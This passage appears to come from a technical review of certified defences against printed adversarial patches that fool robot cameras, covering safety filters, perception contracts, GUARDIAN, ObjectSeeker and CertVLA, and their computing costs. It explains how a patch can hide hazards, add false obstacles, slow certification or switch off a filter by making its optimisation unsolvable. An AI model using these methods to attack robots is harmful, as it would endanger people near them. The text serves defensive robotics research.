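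This proof would use a patch certificate only to meet the requirement that the list be complete and accurate. Researchers in formal verification call such a requirement a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a contract that assigns to each true state the set of outputs that the perception system may produce there. The contract must have conformance, which means that the real outputs always lie in these sets, and correctness, which means that the controller keeps the robot safe for every output in them. The robust barrier condition provides correctness, and the certificate would have to prove conformance for images that contain patches.

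A robot doesn't know its true state at run time, so Miao and colleagues apply the contract in reverse. They compute all the states that could have produced the current output and choose the command for the riskiest one. If the measured distance is 1 m and the contract allows errors of 0.2 m, the hazard may be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 m away. The riskiest distance is 0.8 m, where the ordinary filter permits 0.5 m/s, the same speed as the robust condition.

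### Missed hazards have no error bound

A hiding attack removes the hazard's constraint from the program, including any margin inside it, rather than shifting the hazard's reported position. In the running example, the filter then passes the full 1 m/s however large ε is.

Dean and colleagues' setting excludes patch attacks because it assumes that the true state determines the image and that each image determines the state. With a patch, the image also depends on what the attacker printed, and a patched image of a hazard may produce the same detector output as an empty counter.

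A perception contract can represent attacks that hide hazards, but doing so can severely restrict the robot. If an attack can hide a hazard at any distance, "no hazard" is a possible output at every distance. A hazard may then be right in front of the robot whenever the detector reports nothing, so the only safe response is to stop. A recovery certificate rules out "no hazard" for the objects it covers. The robot could safely keep driving when the detector reports nothing only if every hazard that might be present had such a certificate.

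A filter can also miss a hazard by guarding against the wrong object. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends Hu and colleagues' AEGIS to protect more of the arm and to follow a moving hazard. A vision-language model names one hazard at the start of each episode. In six of 624 simulated episodes, the model gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded against a different object. No attacker was involved. The overall collision rate didn't reveal the errors, because it was 22.44% with both the model's own names and corrected ones.

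### Averages do not protect a particular object

ObjectSeeker's certified recall of 18.0% on VOC is the share of objects that have a certificate, not the chance that a laptop on the counter survives each attack. An attacker can choose to hide an object that has no certificate. The safety proof also requires a certificate for every relevant hazard. If certificates were independent, all three hazards would have one in only 0.6% of three-hazard scenes.

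Bounds learned from data have a related problem. Dean and colleagues note that their proof needs an error bound at every point, whereas analyses of machine learning usually concern the average error. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022), a statistical model estimates a set that contains the true state with high probability, and a second procedure searches for a controller that is safe throughout that set. The search can fail if very different states produce the same perceived state, as happens in a successful hiding attack. Even when it succeeds, the sets describe errors like those in the samples, not the ones an attacker would choose.

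Miao and colleagues' experiments show that even a small share of bad estimates can matter a lot. They simulated a car following another vehicle in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, every run was safe. With camera-based perception, 45 runs were unsafe, mostly because they deliberately chose severe fog and rain. Their correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the average trip by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state fell outside the set that the learned contract allowed.

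On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If frames were independent, it would contain the true state in ten consecutive frames only 40% of the time. This is the chance that the proof applies throughout those frames, but a run can still be safe if the set misses the true state in some of them. None of these runs involved an attacker.

### One patch can affect many frames

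Engineers often hope that a detector will catch in later frames a hazard it missed in earlier ones. Suppose a detector misses a hazard in 10% of frames and the camera takes ten frames a second. The robot in the running example needs 0.7 seconds, or seven frames, to enter the 0.3 m zone. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the hazard in all seven frames would be one in ten million.

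A printed patch makes missed detections dependent across frames. The patch, the hazard and the lighting are nearly the same in the next frame, so a patch that hides the hazard once will probably hide it again. The chance of seven misses in a row may then be close to the chance of a single miss. A rule that keeps any hazard detected in the last seven frames would help against random misses but hardly at all against a printed patch.

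Dependence between frames does not weaken the guarantee for objects certified in every frame, because each certificate already covers the worst-case patch. But a certificate applies only to its own frame, and the patch may appear larger in the next. The proof therefore requires a certificate in every frame for as long as the hazard matters.

### Hazards that appear too late

The proof also requires a safe start, and a hazard that enters the list late creates a new start. The running example lets the robot change speed instantly. For a real robot that brakes at 2 m/s², the barrier function must include the braking distance:

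h = d − 0.3 m − v²/(2 × 2 m/s²)

If the hazard enters the list when it is 0.5 m away and the robot is moving at 1 m/s, then h is −0.05 m. Even with full braking, the robot stops 0.25 m from the hazard, inside the 0.3 m zone. For a safe start, the robot must detect the hazard at a true distance of at least 0.55 m. If the measurement may be 0.2 m too long, the measured distance must be at least 0.75 m.

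This means a patch can cause a collision by hiding the hazard only until the robot can no longer stop in time. A certificate has to apply before that point to help prevent the collision.

### Invented hazards can leave no safe command

Certified detectors don't prevent an attacker from adding false boxes, and each false box adds a constraint. Suppose the detector reports one hazard 0.4 m in front of the robot and another 0.4 m behind it. Without an error margin, the robot may move at up to 0.1 m/s in either direction, so it can stand still. With a 0.2 m margin to protect against wrong distances, the robot must back away from the hazard in front at 0.1 m/s or more while also moving forward from the one behind at 0.1 m/s or more. No command satisfies both constraints, so the program has no solution.

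The outcome depends on the software. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, which is safe here if the hazards don't move. A slack variable would also let the robot stand still in this symmetric case, but in other cases it could weaken the constraint for a real hazard to satisfy one for an invented hazard. Agarwal's filter executes and logs the unfiltered command, so an attacker who could make that program impossible to solve would switch off the filter without hiding any hazards. Agarwal presents the system's collision reduction as an empirical result, not a guarantee, and lists safe fallback behaviour as future work.

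The same experiments suggest that perfect perception would not prevent every collision. In simulated episodes where the hazard moved 300 mm, the unfiltered policy disturbed the hazard in 46.0% of episodes and the filtered one in 22.4%. When Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and true motion, the figure was still 18.4%. The test is strict, since moving the hazard by just over 1 mm counts as a collision. The remaining collisions probably result from simplifications that Agarwal describes and that a patch certificate would not change, such as an approximate model of how the arm's links move and the lack of any constraint on the elbow and upper arm.

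### GUARDIAN's verified state bounds

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) is the existing system closest to a combined proof. Rober and colleagues note that barrier methods can already allow for measurement error, but that nobody had worked out how to determine this error under an adversarial attack. *GUARDIAN* computes it from each camera frame.

They assume that the attacker can change every pixel by at most a small amount. The clean image therefore lies within that amount of the image the robot sees. GUARDIAN then works as follows:

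1. A neural network verifier computes upper and lower bounds on the estimated state over all images within the permitted change.
2. The system widens these bounds by the largest error that the network makes on clean images. The result is a box of states that contains the true one.
3. For the proposed command, the system finds the worst outcome over all the states in the box and all permitted disturbances. If every outcome leaves the robot able to stay safe, it passes the command.
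4. Otherwise, it issues the command whose worst outcome is best.

GUARDIAN judges the outcomes with a function V instead of a hand-written barrier function. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes V before deployment by treating control as a game against the worst possible disturbances. V is non-negative exactly where the robot can still stay safe, so it already accounts for limits on steering and braking.

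The safety theorem also assumes that, near the edge of the safe set, one direction of control is safe for every state the robot might be in. The box of possible states must also be small enough, which the system has to check while it runs. If a hazard could be on either side of an arm, moving left may be safe for some of the hazard's possible positions and dangerous for others, so the theorem would not apply. The theorem covers only systems with a single control input, or systems that split into such parts.

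Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from 8 × 16-pixel images. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five of the usual 255 brightness steps. The aircraft left the runway without a filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN.

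All 100,000 simulated paths that were consistent with the computed bounds stayed on the runway. For about 3 m of the route, the box of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn there, which moved every possible state in a safe direction.

In another test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. When three of the landmarks lay nearly in a line, the same attack caused larger errors in some places than in others. GUARDIAN's bounds widened where the errors were larger, and the filter became more conservative there. All of GUARDIAN's simulated paths stayed safe, whereas a standard reachability filter did not always keep the vehicle safe.

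Rober and colleagues then compared GUARDIAN with three barrier methods on a system with one state variable, which had to stay between −1 and 1. The three were the measurement-robust version, the robust version, and the method from *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), which adjusts the robust version's margin while the system runs. The measurement error had a greater effect near the lower limit.

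| Filter | Sensor error up to 0.1 | Sensor error up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust barrier | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | The optimisation failed |
| Robust barrier | Safe, and equally cautious at both limits | Guarantee only for an enlarged set |
| Robust barrier with adjusted margin | Broke the lower limit | Guarantee only for an enlarged set |
| GUARDIAN | Safe | Safe |

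The comparison shows the value of an error bound that depends on the current observation. However, the test was small and used a simple system, and Rober and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier methods were not designed for adversarial attacks.

GUARDIAN doesn't cover patches, which can change a few pixels by any amount. The verifier could in principle allow every value inside one patch-sized region, repeat the calculation for each position, and combine the resulting boxes. This would take 105 calculations for a 2 × 2 patch in an 8 × 16 image, but 244,601 for a 60 × 60 patch in a 640 × 480 image. The bounds would probably also be much looser, because each pixel under the patch could vary over its full range. GUARDIAN also doesn't cover attacks that hide objects. Its network always returns the same few quantities, such as the distance from the centreline, whereas a hazard detector returns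 a list from which an object can disappear.

### Treating unverified space as hazardous

One repair is to have the filter keep the robot inside space that other evidence has shown to be clear, rather than away from detected hazards. A hidden hazard then lies in unverified space, which the robot doesn't enter. If the robot has verified only the next 0.6 m, it treats the edge of that region as a hazard and may drive at 0.3 m/s, even if the detector detects nothing ahead.

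This repair avoids the need to detect every hazard but requires proof that hazards are absent. ObjectSeeker's certificates only establish that the detector will still find certain objects. A segmentation certificate for pixels labelled "table" comes closer to what the filter needs. However, Yatsura and colleagues' recovery method certified correct labels for fewer than half of all pixels, even against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. An image classifier that certifies "no blade" can be wrong about any blade small enough for a mask to cover.

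An attacker could still obstruct the robot by leaving sheets around the room, since no camera-based method can verify what a sheet covers. The robot would lose working space but wouldn't hit a hidden object, which is a better failure for robots that can safely stand still.

### Remembering hazards seen from afar

A robot can also keep hazards on its list after the detector stops reporting them. This helps with patches that grow in the image as the robot approaches. In the earlier example, a certificate for patches covering 2% of the image stops holding when a 10 cm sheet is closer than 0.77 m. If the robot records the hazard's position before then, it can use that position for the rest of the approach. The error bound must grow to include any drift in the robot's estimate of its own position.

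The most important rule in a filter that remembers hazards is when to delete them. If the filter deletes a hazard once the detector stops reporting it, a patch that hides the hazard can also remove it from memory. The filter should delete a hazard only on evidence that the patch can't control, such as a person's confirmation or a reading from another sensor. Since no available method certifies bounding boxes at run time, the filter can't limit its memory to certified detections and would have to keep them all. An attacker who showed the robot a printed sheet for a few seconds could then leave false hazards in memory for hours.

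Remembering a hazard's position works much less well when the hazard moves. For objects that stayed still, Agarwal found that fixing the hazard's position at the start of an episode was no worse than tracking it, with collision rates of 25.2% and 27.0% respectively. But when the hazard moved 25 mm from its recorded position, the filter kept 82% of its protective effect, and at 50 mm, 28%. Tracking reduces this loss, but Agarwal's tracker follows the hazard in camera images, so a patch may disrupt it.

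The robot could instead enlarge the remembered region at the hazard's top speed. For a person who walks at up to 1 m/s, the region grows by a metre in every direction each second, so it soon fills a kitchen. The robot can therefore do little with a remembered person's position except stop until a reliable sensor finds them again.

### Collision limits from other sensors

The most promising repair is to stop using the camera for collision avoidance. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, or a time-of-flight depth camera can detect surfaces without recognising objects. If the filter adds a collision constraint for every measured surface near the arm, it needs no object detector to avoid collisions. A printed pattern that hides a laptop from the detector leaves the laptop's surface in the depth data. The filter should use the raw depth points, because in a system like Brunke and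 colleagues', an image network first groups the points into objects, and a patch could cause it to leave some of them out.

Attackers can also fool other sensors, by choosing materials that distort depth readings or by using a laser to inject false lidar points. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that checks sensors against one another. For each estimate of a drone's position, it uses a known map to predict the lidar scan, and it discards estimates whose predictions don't match the real scan. If the lidar itself seems compromised, the defense looks for a sector of the scan whose removal restores the match.

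In simulation, Zhang and colleagues shifted the readings of one of the drone's two navigation sensors by 20 m and added a false obstacle to the lidar scan. Their defense identified the false data, and the drone avoided the buildings. With a controller that relied on the faulty sensor, the drone entered the unsafe area.

The proof assumes that an attacker can alter only a narrow sector of the scan, normally up to 8° wide. It also guarantees a probability that the drone stays safe, which falls by a fixed amount with every control step. At 45 steps a second, a robot takes 162,000 steps an hour, so the loss per step would have to be below about 6 in 100 million to keep the hourly loss under 1%. In a kitchen, a map made in the morning doesn't show a knife that someone put down at noon, so if the filter discards a sector of the scan, it must treat that whole sector as hazardous.

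Checks between sensors can only catch attacks that make the readings inconsistent. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can drive a system into an unsafe state with almost no chance that any anomaly detector will flag the attack. The danger is greatest for systems that quickly become unstable without control, such as a balancing robot. Their attacker can replace entire images and may also need to falsify other sensors, so an attacker with only a printed patch has much less power. The result still shows that an anomaly detector can't replace a certificate.

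If collision limits are based on depth, only the semantic constraints depend on the camera. Depth data could also locate each object, so the camera image would be needed only to classify it. The system would crop the image around each object and certify the label with a masking defense, so it would not need a certified detector.

Cropping an image increases the share of it that a patch covers. A 60 × 60 patch covers 1.2% of a 640 × 480 image but 9% of a 200 × 200 crop. PatchCleanser certified 46% of ImageNet images against a patch covering about that share of the image. The rate might be higher for a robot that chooses from a short list of household objects. The certificate would hold only if the patch couldn't influence where the system crops the image, so the object's outline would have to come from a sensor that the patch can't affect.

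## Computing time and accuracy on robot hardware

Most certified patch defenses run a neural network on many altered copies of each image, so a certified prediction takes much longer than an ordinary one. Because the robot and the people around it keep moving during this delay, the robot must drive more slowly or keep a larger distance from hazards. Any loss of accuracy also causes needless stops and detours.

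### Network runs for each decision

The table shows how many times each defense runs its main network per camera frame. The counts for PatchCleanser, HiCert and MRCert assume 36 masks.

| Defense | What it protects | Runs per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1 |
| Gaussian smoothing | A label, against faint changes only | 100 to predict, 100,100 to certify |
| Median smoothing | Boxes, against faint changes only | 2,000 |
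| Band voting | A label | 224, each on a narrow band |
| PatchCleanser | A label | 36 if all labels agree, otherwise up to 666 |
| HiCert | A label, by raising alerts | 37 |
| MRCert | A label, with a run-time certificate | 7,807 to certify an unpatched frame |
| CertMask | A label | 1,176 |
| ObjectSeeker | Boxes | 121 with 30 lines in each direction, 41 with 10 |
| CertVLA with 64 masks | Robot actions | 66 to 4,161 |

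PatchCleanser needs at most 666 runs instead of 1,296 if the system stores its results, because applying two masks in either order gives the same picture. MRCert needs the same 666 runs, plus one on the unmasked frame and 7,140 on combinations of three masks. This total is the highest of any patch defense here.

For CertVLA, Lu and colleagues run the policy once on the unmasked frame and then test the singly masked images, or anchors, in turn. If the first anchor passes, this takes 1 + 1 + 64 = 66 runs. If every anchor fails only the last of its 64 checks, it takes 1 + 64 × 65 = 4,161 runs. Storing results would lower this maximum to 2,081 if all masks use the same fill colour and the policy always gives the same output for the same image.

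An attacker can therefore slow some of these defenses down. When a patch makes the prediction on one of PatchCleanser's 36 copies differ from the rest, the number of runs rises from 36 to 71, and further differing predictions add more runs. A robot that relies on PatchCleanser or CertVLA needs a deadline, after which it treats an unfinished check as an alert. ObjectSeeker always makes the same number of runs, so its running time is easier to predict.

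### Measured times

Xiang and colleagues timed ObjectSeeker on NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics processors (GPUs), which are made for workstations. Their fastest setting takes 40 ms per image, or 25 images a second. It uses eight GPUs, images resized to 640 pixels, and 10 lines in each direction instead of the default 30, which reduces the number of detector runs per image from 121 to 41.

With 1,280-pixel images, the same 41 runs took 117.4 ms on eight GPUs and 770.6 ms on one. The single GPU needed about 19 ms per run, including the time to prune boxes. At that rate, the default 121 runs would take an estimated 2.3 seconds.

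DetectorGuard takes about twice as long to run as an undefended detector. Xiang and colleagues found that it certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when running time is limited to less than about 20 times that of an undefended detector. With more computing time, ObjectSeeker certifies many more objects than DetectorGuard. A robot with a small computer may therefore get more protection from DetectorGuard, but with false alerts.

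GUARDIAN, the filter that computes bounds on the robot's state from each frame, took 32 ± 3 ms per step. Rober and colleagues ran it on an Intel i7-6700K, a desktop processor, and their simulated aircraft had 100 ms for each step. But its images had only 8 × 16 pixels. A 640 × 480 image has 2,400 times as many, and the verifier's computation grows with the size of the network that processes the images. Even for the 8 × 16 images, if GUARDIAN had to repeat the 32 ms calculation for all 105 positions of a 2 × 2 patch, each step would take 3.4 seconds.

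GUARDIAN also has to compute its safety function before deployment, on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the aircraft's three variables give a million points. The seven joint angles of an arm would give 100 trillion, so the method would need an approximation for an arm.

Lyu and colleagues publish no running times for CertMask.

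### From a workstation to a robot

The ObjectSeeker and GUARDIAN timings were measured on workstation and desktop hardware, so they don't show how fast either system would run on an embedded board such as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin or Jetson Thor. Few mobile robots can carry eight workstation GPUs or power them from a battery. A remote server could house the GPUs, but the network connection would add delay, and the robot would need a safe response to a lost connection.

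A designer can get a first estimate of the computing time by timing one run of the detector on the robot's own board and multiplying by the count in the table. The test should last long enough for the board to warm up, since many boards slow down to limit heat. It should also run with the robot's other software active, because the detector may share the processor with mapping and control.

Repeated runs are much less practical with vision-language models. If one answer took a second, for example, HiCert's 37 runs would take 37 seconds and PatchCleanser's maximum of 666 would take 11 minutes. Smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies, the largest number that Seferis and colleagues used, would take almost three hours. At these speeds, a vision-language model could check a counter before the robot starts work, but it couldn't detect a hand reaching across the counter in time.

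### How delay becomes distance

Suppose one detector run takes 10 ms on the robot's computer. ObjectSeeker's 121 runs would take 1.21 s if run one after another, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel about 0.6 m before the result arrives.

If the robot starts on a new frame only after finishing the last one, it relies on each result until the next arrives. The information it uses can therefore be up to 2.42 s old, twice the time needed to process one frame. A hazard that appears just after the camera takes a frame can go unreported for almost that long.

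Let t be this longest delay, v the robot's speed, and d the distance at which a hazard first appears. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and must stop 0.3 m away from the hazard, it needs

d ≥ 0.3 m + vt + v²/(2 × 2 m/s²)

This is the earlier braking condition with one new term, vt, the distance the robot covers before it detects the hazard. The table gives the highest speed that satisfies this condition if a stationary hazard, such as a box someone puts on the floor, appears 1 m ahead. It assumes ObjectSeeker detects the box in the next frame, and it leaves out errors in the box's position.

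| ObjectSeeker setting | Time per frame | Basis | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 runs, 640-pixel images, eight GPUs | 0.04 s | Measured | 1.5 m/s |
| 41 runs, 1,280-pixel images, eight GPUs | 0.12 s | Measured | 1.3 m/s |
| 41 runs, 1,280-pixel images, one GPU | 0.77 s | Measured | 0.42 m/s |
| 121 runs at 10 ms each | 1.21 s | Assumed | 0.28 m/s |
| 121 runs, 1,280-pixel images, one GPU | 2.3 s | Estimated | 0.15 m/s |

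During a 2.42 s delay, a person walking toward the robot at 1 m/s covers 2.4 m, so no robot speed would be safe if the person first appeared 1 m away. The robot would need a faster sensor to detect people.

The barrier-function filter can run without waiting for the detector. Its quadratic program needs the robot's current position, which comes from wheel or joint sensors, and the stored positions of the hazards. Brunke and colleagues' filter runs 45 times a second, so it could correct the command about 54 times while ObjectSeeker processed one frame in 1.21 s. If a hazard is already on the list and doesn't move, the robot's distance to it stays up to date, and the detector's slowness has almost no effect. The delay matters for new or moving hazards.

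An arm can also stand still while it computes, but this loses working time. Suppose one run of a policy takes 100 ms and each query yields 0.8 s of motion. CertVLA's minimum of 66 runs would take 6.6 s, so the arm would move only 11% of the time. With 4,161 runs, it would wait about seven minutes for each 0.8 s of motion. Waiting is safe only if the scene doesn't change in the meantime, because the arm acts on an image taken before the wait.

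### Savings that keep the certificate, and savings that weaken it

Running the masked copies of each frame in parallel shortens the delay without changing the proof. Eight GPUs made ObjectSeeker 6.6 times as fast as one, which is nearly ideal for 41 runs, since at least one GPU has to handle six of them. Giving each GPU its own frame instead would not shorten the delay. A result would arrive about every 0.1 s, but each would still take 0.77 s to compute.

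A single GPU can process several copies as a batch, which saves time until the GPU is fully used. Batching can change rounding errors, so the same image may get a slightly different score in a different batch. The masking proofs assume identical outputs for identical images, so the designer should fix the batch layout or leave a small allowance around each threshold.

Some checks are hard to run in parallel. PatchCleanser can't choose its second masks until the first round ends. CertVLA drops an anchor at its first failed check, which avoids the remaining checks but requires running them in sequence. Running all 64 checks for an anchor at once would waste some of them but might still finish sooner.

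Using fewer masks reduces computation but hides more of the scene. On an image 640 pixels wide, ObjectSeeker's 30 vertical lines are 21 pixels apart, while 10 lines would be 59 pixels apart. With 10 lines, the nearest line that misses the patch can be almost 59 pixels away from it, so the mask may cover that much of a neighbouring hazard. The proof still holds, but fewer objects may be certified. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall rises gradually with the number of lines and gains very little beyond 30.

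The trade-off between computing time and accuracy is steeper in CertVLA. For a 38-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, PatchCleanser's formula gives masks 61 pixels wide for an 8 × 8 set and 84 pixels wide for a 4 × 4 set. The smaller set lowers the maximum number of runs from 4,161 to 273, but each mask hides 14% of the image instead of 7%. Lu and colleagues found that, for a fixed patch size, using more and smaller masks raised certified success for both policies they compared.

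CertMask's results suggest the opposite. Against a patch covering 3% of the image, its formula gives 1,080 masks if six must cover each patch position and 196 if one is enough. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 78.6% with single coverage and 74.0% with sixfold coverage, and clean accuracy of 82.0% and 84.5%, respectively. Repeating the single-coverage masks six times gave the same two figures, as expected, because the repeated runs process identical images. The smaller set therefore looks like the better choice for a robot, subject to the earlier doubts about what CertMask's certified accuracy measures.

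Reducing image size from 1,280 to 640 pixels made ObjectSeeker three times as fast and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but at 320 pixels certified recall fell to 41.2%. These values are close to ObjectSeeker's results for patches far from the object, so they may understate the loss when the patch lies on it. The certificate holds only at the resolution for which the defender computed it, because resizing changes what the detector finds.

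A network can also save time by not processing hidden pixels. In Salman and colleagues' band voting, a band 19 pixels wide touches at most three of the image's 14 columns of tiles. The transformer therefore processes at most 42 of 196 tiles per run, so 224 runs take no more computation than about 48 full ones. ObjectSeeker could save time similarly. Each of its lines produces two masked images whose visible parts add up to one full image, so if the detector processed only the visible parts, the 121 runs would cover the area of 61 images. The proof would still hold, but the defender would have to recompute certified recall with cropped images, since a detector may respond differently to a cropped image than to a masked one. PatchCURE, described earlier, keeps PatchCleanser's guarantee but gives up some accuracy to avoid repeating the early layers.

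Xiang and colleagues suggest applying ObjectSeeker to only some of the frames in real-time systems, in which case the certificate covers only those frames. A printed sheet that hides a certifiable hazard will usually still be there in the next checked frame, so the main effect is a longer delay. If the camera takes ten frames a second and ObjectSeeker checks every tenth, the check may begin up to a second after a new hazard appears.

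An ordinary detector can cover the frames between checks, as long as it can only add hazards to the list. An attacker using a screen instead of a sheet could try to show the pattern only between checks, so the robot should randomly choose which frames to check.

### What lost accuracy costs in use

False alerts reduce a robot's working time. DetectorGuard's false-alert rate with YOLOR was 5.2% on VOC, but Xiang and colleagues measured only 0.2% on the street scenes in KITTI. At ten frames a second, a robot that pauses for 2 s at each alert works 49% of the time at the VOC rate and 96% at the KITTI rate. On a real robot, the alerts would probably come in clusters, since successive frames look alike.

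Zhou and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems usually put safety before usefulness, citing maintenance shutdowns at nuclear plants and false alarms in earthquake detection. The comparison suits a robot that carries dangerous chemicals better than one that clears tables, because the owner of a table-clearing robot may switch off a warning that interrupts every meal.

A filter can also prevent harm by stopping the robot from doing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* with an arm that had to pick up a bag without spilling its contents. Without a filter, the arm's policy spilled them. A filter that switched abruptly to a safe fallback prevented the spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. A smoother filter adjusted the policy's motion early, and the share of runs that were both safe and successful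 rose from 38% to 80%.

The abrupt filter relied on a learned danger score that barely changed until the arm was close to failure, so it couldn't distinguish a slightly risky motion from a safe one. Nakamura and colleagues trained the score to change gradually and trained the filter on the motions the policy actually makes. Their experiment involved no patches, and their learned filter has no formal guarantee, but the work is relevant here because a hazard that repeatedly appears on and disappears from a detector's list changes the constraints just as abruptly.

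Inaccurate boxes lead to detours. Suppose an arm has to move a gripper 15 cm wide between two cups 40 cm apart. With exact positions, the gripper has 12.5 cm to spare on each side. If the filter allows for the 11.7 cm sideways error from the earlier example, only 0.8 cm remains on each side. If the cups were 38 cm apart, the filter would block the gap and the arm would have to go around.

False boxes have the same effect, and a designer can't remove them without losing real hazards. Xiang and colleagues found that lowering the confidence threshold for boxes from masked images certifies more objects but adds incorrect boxes on clean images. Even without a defense, YOLOR's precision on VOC drops quickly once it finds more than 80% of the objects. At the setting used for ObjectSeeker's main VOC results, the detector misses one object in five with no attacker present, and a patch certificate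 can't protect those objects.

Small hazards are the hardest to certify. A knife blade 2 cm wide is about 12 pixels wide at 1 m in the 640 × 480 camera image from the earlier example, and only about 6 pixels wide if the system halves the image's width to save time. Xiang and colleagues also found that larger objects are more likely to have a certificate, and that size matters most when the patch lies on the object. A robot may therefore have good protection for a sofa but almost none for a more dangerous object such as a blade.

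### From benchmark photographs to homes and warehouses

ObjectSeeker's results vary widely even among benchmarks. With YOLOR, its certified recall against far patches was higher on KITTI than on VOC, but its certified recall against patches on the object was lower on KITTI (10.3%) than on VOC (18.0%). These results don't predict how well the defense would work in a warehouse aisle with stacked boxes, or on a counter that a wrist camera views from above.

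The hazards differ too. VOC's 20 categories include people, bottles and chairs but not knives. MS-COCO includes knives, but its average over 80 categories could be high even if the results for knives were poor.

The settings may also need to change. Xiang and colleagues chose different confidence thresholds for VOC and MS-COCO and state that each detector and dataset needs its own. They split the VOC test images at random into two halves and found almost identical curves for both, which shows that the settings don't depend on a few particular photographs. Because both halves came from the same collection, the test doesn't show that the settings would suit a new building.

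A better test uses pictures from the robot's own camera in the place where it will work. The defender labels the hazards, sets the patch size from the largest sheet and the shortest distance that the threat model allows, and computes certified recall on the robot's own software. With 300 independently sampled hazards, a certified recall of 18% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Three hundred successive frames of the same knife would give a much less reliable estimate, because they show almost the same scene. The test should also report each dangerous category separately, because certified recall may be high for chairs but low for knives.
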